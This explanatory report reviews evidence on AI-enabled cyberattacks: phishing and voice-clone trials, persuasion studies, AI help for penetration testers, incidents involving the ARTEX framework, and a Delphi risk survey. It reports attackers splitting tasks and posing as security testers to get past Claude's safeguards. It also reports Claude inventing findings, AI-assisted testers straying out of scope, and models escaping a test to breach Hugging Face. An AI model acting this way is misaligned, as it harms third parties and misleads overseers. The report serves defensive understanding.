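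No organisation can fix everything at once. NCSC New Zealand recommends listing the open-source components in use and ranking their flaws by how much damage each flaw could do, how accessible the affected systems are and how easy the flaw is to exploit. At Tarnfield, a serious flaw in the login program, which anyone on the internet can reach, would come before an equally serious one in a machine that only a few administrators can use.

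## Experiments on people: phishing, cloned voices, persuasion and help for novices

Researchers use controlled experiments to measure how well AI deceives people and how much it helps human hackers. In the first large trial of personalised AI phishing, about 10% of university staff clicked on emails AI had tailored to them, compared with about 4% for generic emails and 24% for emails a person had tailored. In a hacking experiment published in November 2026, participants with an AI assistant scored on average more than twice as high as those without one.

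### How a phishing trial works

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person. In a trial, researchers randomly divide people into groups and send each group a different kind of email. Each recipient gets a unique link to a harmless page, so the server can record who clicked.

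The best-known trial first appeared in December 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them the study was about marketing emails. For about half of the participants, an AI agent searched the web, compiled a personal profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

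In the control group, 12% of people clicked on an adapted spam email. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that people could correct before sending. Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 35% to 70%. The AI emails clearly did better than the spam, but the trial was too small to show that AI was as good as the experts. The AI emails also had an advantage because they could mention a person's projects and contacts, while the experts' emails relied on more general facts such as the person's field.

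Microsoft's *Digital Defence Report 2025* also gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard phishing. It does not mention that human experts also reached 54% in the trial that produced the same figures. A reader could easily conclude that AI had made phishing four and a half times as effective, when the trial found no difference between AI and human experts.

Click rates also depend heavily on who receives the emails. Carrier Management (2025) describes a test that Heiding ran with the news agency Reuters, in which about 11% of 108 older American volunteers clicked on AI-written emails. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

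### Automated research on thousands of targets

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, summarised what it found about the person, picked a plausible sender and wrote the email. The software ran small models on the researchers' own computer. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails using the same kind of information, spending seven minutes per person.

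| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails because it divides by the number sent. It reports that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but 10.0% is about 2.4 times the 4.1% for generic emails written by a person.

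Both factors probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while only about one in seven recipients of the generic emails did. Among those who did, about 7% clicked on the AI's generic email and about 5% on the one written by a person. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

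The AI's main advantage was its cost. It produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or 3 cents each, taking 45 seconds per email. In an eight-hour day it could write 640 emails and get about 66 clicks, while a person taking seven minutes per email could write 68 and get about 17. This is throughput uplift, since the AI's emails had a much lower click rate than a skilled person's but it could write far more of them.

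More information about a target did not always make the AI-tailored emails more effective. Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on them, compared with more than 12% of the others. With more material, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. These targets may also have been more careful, although their click rate on generic emails was only slightly lower than the others'.

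In a survey experiment, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails at four levels of personal detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled between the lowest level and the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people suspicious, which may be another reason why extra details can backfire. The participants knew that every email was fake, so the survey measured only what they said they would do.

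The evidence is mixed on whether AI writes better phishing emails than people. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested generic emails on about 9,000 people at another university and found that emails written by AI were as effective as those written by communications professionals. SecurityWeek reports that in experiments by the security company Hoxhunt, AI was 31% less effective than human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. In the German trial, people did much better than AI, but the trial used small models that an attacker could run privately. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models.

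### From a click to a loss

A click is only one step in a fraud. The email has to get past the spam filter, and after the click the victim usually has to type a password or approve a payment. Later checks can still stop the attack. The number of successful frauds is roughly:

$$\text{frauds} = n \times p_{\text{delivered}} \times p_{\text{click}} \times p_{\text{complies}} \times p_{\text{no check stops it}}$$

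At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while another 934, about 5% of the total, got through and caused an incident. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails and 5% get past the filter. If 10% of those 500 recipients click, and one in five of the 50 who click types a password, 10 attempts remain. If later checks stop nine of those, one fraud succeeds.

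Tailored emails may get past filters far more often. Czybik and colleagues had the university let their emails through during the trial, but tested its commercial filter separately, and it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. If nearly all 10,000 emails arrive, the same calculation gives 20 frauds instead of one. Getting past the filter could therefore matter more than any gain in click rate the trials have measured.

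Better filters could remove much of that advantage. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to judge 381 emails. It recognised 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a company to use the filter. A filter that wrongly blocked 15% of real mail would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 18 through.

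How researchers recruit people can raise or lower click rates. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails, which may have made them more willing to click. The German university warned its staff a week before the phishing emails started and gave them training material, which probably made them more careful. Staff could not opt out, however, so the result does not depend on who volunteered.

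If an intruder needs only one employee to click, the click rate matters less as the number of targets grows. Suppose 50 employees at Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, each receive a phishing email. If each has a 4% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 87%. At 10%, it is 99.5%. With five recipients, the same increase in click rate raises the chance from 18% to 41%. AI tailoring therefore helps the attacker most when there are few possible targets, such as the handful of people who can approve a large payment.

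### Scams that build trust over days

In romance baiting, a scammer befriends a stranger online, builds trust and eventually steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether an AI agent could build that trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The software added typing delays, small errors and offline hours to make the AI seem human.

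On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

That difference comes from only about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. People also risk far less by installing an app than by handing over savings. Still, the volunteers had a week to notice that something was wrong, and many trusted the AI enough to do what it asked.

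### Cloned voices and faces

A voice clone imitates a particular person's speech from recordings, sometimes only a few minutes long. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

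Other studies of how accurately people detect voice deepfakes vary widely in their results. Many report accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a study in which 529 listeners were right on 73% of trials. Training can improve accuracy, but a background in computing does not seem to.

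Two small studies found worse results. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 people, half with AI voices and half with human ones. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI recordings also contained. The clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. These listeners also did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, although they rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

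Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that cloned voices can sound as real as human voices, but not more real. In some earlier studies, however, people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. Bhatti and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 studies which found that people detect deepfakes in general inconsistently, and often too poorly to be relied on.

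Even the better detection rates would be of little use to a bank. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls a day, ten of them use a cloned voice, and staff judge both real and cloned voices correctly 73% of the time. They would catch about seven clones but wrongly suspect about 2,700 genuine customers, so only about one in 370 suspected calls would be fraudulent.

People in these experiments know that some voices are fake and listen for signs of it, while an employee at Tarnfield who gets a call from the "chief executive" has no such warning and may be in a hurry. The employee has some advantages, such as knowing how the real executive talks and being able to ask questions. The safest response is to call back on a known number, because that works however convincing the voice is.

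### Political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion measure how far people's opinions move. In the largest, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants gave their opinion on an issue before and after talking with a model, and the researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade. The team released an earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in July 2025 and published the results in Science that December.

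A model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than its size or the information it had about the participant. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective approach. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. More than a third of the change in opinion remained after a month.

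In a companion study published in Nature the same month, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

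These results can't be applied directly to an election. Participants had agreed to a conversation and gave it their attention, while most voters would never start one with a campaign's chatbot. If a conversation moves opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale but only 2% of voters have one, the average shift across all voters is 0.1 points. Opposing campaigns can also use the same models. The threat would be greater if services people already use included persuasive models that had secretly been instructed to change users' minds.

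Personalisation also appears to matter less for persuasion than for phishing. Knowing the recipient's job can make a fake email plausible, but it adds little to an argument about taxes. An operation to change opinions may therefore need less personal data than one to steal passwords.

### AI help for human hackers

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps human attackers by having 40 people attack identical practice networks for eight hours. The exercise was a penetration test, in which a tester has permission to break into a system and reports the weaknesses found. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, while the other could not use any language model. Reviewers gave each confirmed finding 1 to 8 points, depending on its severity.

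| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The median score more than quadrupled with AI, but the highest score came from someone without it. This suggests that AI helped weaker testers more than the strongest ones, although a low score in one exercise doesn't show that someone is a novice.

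The researchers also ran the agent alone once. It scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but didn't get into the internal network. They conclude that people and AI together can get deeper into a network than either usually can alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because 7 of the 20 people with AI didn't get in either, so an equally good agent would fail about a third of the time. The model was also not among the strongest available. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs without human help.

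The AI group made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 in the other group, though four people made most of them. Going out of scope can cause legal problems for a professional tester. It can also expose a criminal, because attacking many unnecessary machines gives defenders more chances to notice.

Few randomised trials have tested how much AI helps complete beginners hack. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) says it is unclear how much AI improves people's performance on security tasks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) asks whether AI can bring a beginner close to the level of entrants in a national hacking contest, but such a comparison can't separate the AI's help from the learner's own talent. The evidence is better in biology, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices'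 accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

AI may help beginners with hacking less than it helped Yu and colleagues' participants, who often had to choose the AI's next target or stop it from going too far. Nearly half of their 1,131 interventions told the AI what to do next, which takes some understanding of the attack. Stronger models may need less of this guidance, so hacking with AI could require less skill even if beginners learn nothing.

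The comparison with no AI at all is also becoming less realistic. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 95% had used AI tools for such testing in the past year. An attacker who already uses last year's model gains only what the new model adds to it.

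## Attacks seen in the wild

On 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used ready-made software that turns an ordinary AI model into a hacking agent, and got in through long-known weaknesses. Documented victims of AI-assisted attacks in 2026 include South Korean banks and the European Commission. Nobody can say how fast these attacks are increasing, because no agency has published a count.

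### Where the evidence comes from

AI developers watch their own services for misuse and can see an attacker's instructions to the model, including failed attempts, which victims rarely see. But they can't see attacks that use another company's model, or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert about ARTEX, the attack software that appears most often in recent reports. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, so an American developer's misuse report would miss that activity.

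Developers can also mistake an attacker for an honest customer. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon study of groups that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for AI models that searched for more keys. The developer's records would show this activity under the key owner's name.

Security companies that investigate break-ins usually have to infer the use of AI from traces in the victim's network. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists typical signs, including very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in network traffic and file names, so investigators can recognise it more easily than other tools. This may be one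 reason it appears in so many reports.

National agencies hear from many victims but tend to publish warnings without statistics. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported "numerous" incidents but declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered one (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

Companies also choose which cases to publish. An alarming case may win customers for a security company or draw attention to how capable an AI developer's models are. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that some developers' warnings about their own models amount to fear-mongering by companies that need investment. But a developer may also keep quiet about a case that makes its safeguards look weak, so it's unclear whether published cases exaggerate the problem or understate it.

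### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and says the attackers got into major technology companies and government agencies. It does not say how many targets or successes were in each sector.

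If "a handful" means three to five, the attackers succeeded against roughly 10–17% of their targets. They chose organisations that were valuable to spies and probably better protected than most, so this figure can't be applied to ordinary companies.

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take.

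Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it calculated the share. It gives two examples of how long each side worked:

| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and copying data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Measured by time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in both examples. But the decisions they kept for themselves may have mattered more than the time spent on them suggests, and people had also built the framework beforehand.

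Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Stronger models may make fewer such errors, since OpenAI's Astra models later completed a long attack on a hardened test network without human help.

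Independent analysts cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* noted that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open-source, and said the new elements were the coordination and volume of activity. Anthropic agrees about the tools but finds them worrying, because other groups could easily copy an attack that needs no special software. The spread of free attack frameworks in 2026 supports this concern.

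The lack of public evidence is a more serious weakness. Anthropic's report names no victims, gives no evidence for the link to China and includes no technical details that other defenders could compare with their own records. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and affected organisations, who may have been able to check more. It also argues that the attackers' request rate, at times several operations per second, proves that the model was working on its own, but ordinary scanning software can work that fast. Anthropic's records of what Claude was asked to do would be better proof, but outsiders can't see them.

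### Models that escaped from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a security test, several of its strongest models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the models obtained login details and found a previously unknown flaw in the process.

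Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. In September, the news site The Record reported that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test.

The models in the OpenAI case were looking for a way through a computer system, as OpenAI had told them to, and nothing reliably kept them inside the test. Much of the news coverage described them as having "gone rogue". *Sovereign by necessity?* rejects this description because it draws attention away from the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

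These incidents are in one respect stronger evidence of capability than tests on a simulated network, because the outside systems belonged to working companies that had not been set up as targets. They show that models can break into at least some real organisations without a person directing each step. But most of the break-ins relied on basic means such as exposed login details, so they are little evidence of how models would perform against well-protected targets. The number of outside systems the models tried and failed to enter is also unknown.

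### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is a scaffold for hacking. A user connects it to an AI model and describes a goal in ordinary language. Its agents then carry out the attack, from reconnaissance to copying data. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition remain available.

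At the start of October, attackers hit seven South Korean financial firms and exposed information about more than 67,000 people, according to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026). *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

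The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX and Claude Code with models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Grok families (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Because the attacker spread the work across several companies' models, no single developer could easily have seen the whole attack.

CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). It found personal details linked to the suspect while analysing the attacker's use of AI. When CrowdStrike published this, police were still investigating whether one person or an organised group was responsible. If it was one person, the case shows how many large firms an individual can now attack within days. Careless attackers may also be overrepresented in the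 evidence, because attackers who leave no personal details behind give investigators much less to report.

CrowdStrike said AI supplied the hacker's tools, but it also blamed the victims' weak security, according to Moon (2026) in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*.

ARTEX was also involved in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. The FBI alert says the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but not how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft attributed the attack to groups backed by the Chinese state.

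### The European Commission

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on its internal systems. It confirmed the incident four weeks later, after Politico had reported it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool.

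The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The Commission has published no evidence about what the AI did or how much people did themselves.

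The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. But Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution. That precaution may have caused some of the disruption, which is the risk Dave Chismon described.

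Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, though the Commission notified some affected individuals. It knew of no ransom demand, and the investigation was still open in November. The attackers' motive is unknown and what they took is unclear, so it's hard to tell whether they failed, were interrupted or got what they wanted.

Regnier defended the delay by saying that publicity about defensive measures can make them less effective. That is reasonable, but it means the public record is always some weeks behind and may leave out incidents that no journalist discovers.

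### The rise since September

Early in 2026, the NCSC worried mainly about newly discovered flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. He expected skilled people to use AI to find hidden flaws, which attackers could then exploit on a large scale. The updates came, but Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

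Attacks did increase, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", the NCSC wrote in November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The AI agents also used common security tools that a typical attacker could already get. As an example, the NCSC said an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

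This may explain why attacks could rise without a clear increase in the number of flaws that Microsoft marks as exploited. If Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, leaves an access key on a public web page, an intruder can use the key without exploiting a software flaw. No software maker can patch that mistake, and the attack doesn't add to Microsoft's count.

The NCSC attributes the rise largely to ready-made frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Agents search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. If one in every thousand internet-facing systems has a forgotten key, a person who checks 20 systems a day would find one about every 50 days, while a group of agents that checks 10,000 a day would find ten a day. Break-ins would rise sharply even if systems were no weaker than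 before.

Some attacks caused downtime for their victims, and others gave the attacker a foothold for later use, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

Other governments reported similar attacks in the same weeks. Otto (2026) writes in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland had confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent. Italy described six agents, with one assigning tasks to the other five, that broke into large numbers of systems within hours. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA agrees with the NCSC that the frameworks add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. These alerts are not fully independent, since CISA's lists the British, Canadian and FBI warnings among its resources.

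Amazon went further than the agencies, saying that Chinese hackers had apparently used another framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities, according to Greig. If Amazon is right, frameworks can sometimes find new flaws during real attacks, even if most attackers don't need them to.

Part of the reported rise could come from better detection. ARTEX became widely known in October, which gave organisations a reason to look for it. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easier to spot, but the NCSC warned that future ones may be harder to detect.

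But new interest in ARTEX probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30–100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, though that figure covers breaches of every kind and doesn't show how many involved AI.

Public alarm can also lead people to blame AI for unrelated problems. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and disruption at large banks happened within days of the FBI's alert. Officials linked none of them to ARTEX or to cyberattacks, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026).

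### Attackers' skill and targets

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. Italy's cybersecurity agency found that frameworks gave less experienced attackers a reach they had rarely had before. But the tools still take some skill to run. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free in order to learn. He expects a larger change if criminals start selling the frameworks as a hosted, pay-per-use service.

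Skilled groups use the same software. Microsoft has seen prominent state-backed Chinese groups use ARTEX, and Google found Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies. The reports therefore show that frameworks are useful to both skilled and unskilled attackers, but not how many attackers needed them. Investigators usually see what an attacker did, and experts and beginners may leave similar traces when an agent does the work.

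People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). But agents can work for hours without help, as in the Italian cases. None of these reports clearly describes an AI system choosing its own victim and carrying out the rest of the attack.

The FBI's November alert lists ten industries that attackers targeted with ARTEX, including finance, government, defence, technology, energy and healthcare. This range fits how attackers use the tool, which is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, old services and apps for staff. Attackers who scan thousands of organisations will break into whichever ones left something open, so their victims may share weak security more than an industry. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, the operators picked each target for its value.

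### Why the reports don't give a rate

The number of AI-assisted attacks that become public, R, depends on much more than the number that happen, A:

$$R = A \times p_{\text{detected}} \times p_{\text{AI recognised}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month. If victims detect half of them, investigators recognise AI in 10% of those, and somebody publishes 20% of the recognised cases, the public learns of 10. If investigators then learn from an alert what to look for and recognise AI in 30%, the number of published cases triples to 30, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. None of these probabilities is known for real attacks, and all of them probably changed in the autumn of 2026.

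Counts of attack software have similar problems. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. A later count that went back to June found 8,427, of which ThreatRoundup says 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. This is good evidence that the withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. But some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and others may never have been used in an attack. Neither count includes panels behind firewalls.

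Lists of attackers are also hard to compare. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software and threat reports, lists one tracked group for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for the company's September 2026 misuse report. The first report covers a single campaign and the second covers misuse in general, so the difference doesn't mean that attacks rose 37-fold.

Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many attacks failed. Anthropic could roughly estimate the rate for the 2025 campaign because it saw what the attackers were doing. For most later cases, the public knows only about organisations that noticed an attack, and an agent may try thousands of systems without most of their owners noticing.

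Even a complete count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how much harm AI had added, because some of the attackers would have broken in without AI. A person could perhaps have found the weaknesses in the South Korean banks too, though more slowly.

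## The expert ranking of sectors, set against incident counts

In a study published in June 2026, experts on AI risk rated information, national security and finance as the sectors most vulnerable to AI. But in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, manufacturing has the most confirmed breaches, while finance comes fifth and information seventh. The experts were rating vulnerability to every kind of AI risk up to 2030, whereas Verizon counted past data thefts and leaks, whether or not they involved AI.

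### How the Delphi study worked

The Delphi method collects expert judgements over several anonymous rounds. Experts give ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then change their ratings. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with well-known colleagues. The written reasons help show whether two people disagree or have just understood a question differently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used this method to compare 24 AI risks. The core team, from the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed.

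The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. If all 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks rated a sector and the median was 5, at least 76 had to choose 4 or 5. According to the paper, more than 60% also had to choose the median itself, although its supplement lists this threshold as 50%.

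Experts agreed most about sectors with very high or very low ratings. The 90% rule doesn't explain this pattern, because it is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where one point either side covers three of the five possible answers. Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, though, because people who see the group's ratings may move towards them without a good reason.

| Sector | Risks the study highlights | Reasons |
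|---|---|---|
| Information | Disinformation, loss of privacy | The sector handles the content and data that people rely on |
| National security | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks | Attackers target it, and AI failures could cause international crises |
| Finance | Fraud, security flaws in AI systems, AI system failures | Criminals attack it directly, and failures can break financial rules |
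| Health care | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance on AI | Medical errors harm people immediately |

Health care had a median rating of 4 for the risks listed. Manufacturing, farming, hospitality and the arts generally had medians of 2 or 3.

Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, stresses that each sector is vulnerable in its own way, Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Slattery says cyberattacks ranked high because AI is good at coding and most modern infrastructure depends on software.

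### The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks

Experts also estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody adds new AI safeguards. The figure fell to 12% with "pragmatic mitigations", which the survey described only as practical, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. These estimates equal constant annual chances of about 4.6% and 2.5% over five years.

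Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The next level down, "severe", covers losses of up to $10 billion, so an attack that cost $50 billion would fit neither.

Experts may also have added up losses in different ways. One participant spread $100 billion over five years to get a threshold of $20 billion a year, and wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. If losses are added up this way, catastrophe is almost certain. Someone who imagined a single huge attack would probably give a much lower probability. If 15% of the experts answered 90% and the rest answered 9%, the average would be about 21%.

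The 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% reflects how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how likely those experts are to be right. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as summaries of belief, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. They found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a loose check because 2% and 21% are about an order of magnitude apart.

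The estimate also can't be used for hacking alone, because the category includes other weapons. Hacking ability appears in a second category, dangerous AI capabilities, which has its own estimate of 21.5%. Adding the two estimates would count some attacks twice.

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. This result depends less on specialists' concern about their own subject, but the category still combines hacking with other weapons.

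### What the overall ranking measures

The ranking averages each sector's ratings across all the risks, including environmental harm, unemployment and the devaluation of creative work. Suppose one sector scores 5 for cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, and 3 for the other 21 risks. With equal weights, its average is 3.25. A second sector that scores 3 for cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, and 4 for the rest, averages about 3.88 and ranks higher despite being less vulnerable to attack.

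The ratings for single risks are therefore more useful than the overall order. MIT's *Delphi findings* sets them out in a grid, with a row for each risk and a column for each sector. It highlights national security for cyberattacks, finance for fraud and information for disinformation. For a company that wants to know about hacking, the cyberattack row is the relevant one.

Even that row has a weakness, because exposure in the study meant contact with AI systems or dependence on them. That definition suits risks such as bad automated decisions better than it suits hacking. An intruder with an AI agent can attack a factory that uses no AI, and old, neglected software may make the factory an easier target than a bank. Saeri and colleagues link the low ratings for manufacturing and hospitality to those sectors' limited use of AI, but using little AI does little to protect them from hackers.

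The study also grouped very different organisations together: power companies with trade and transport; manufacturers with farms, mines and builders; and charities and religious organisations with hotels and restaurants.

One participant objected to the last grouping, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

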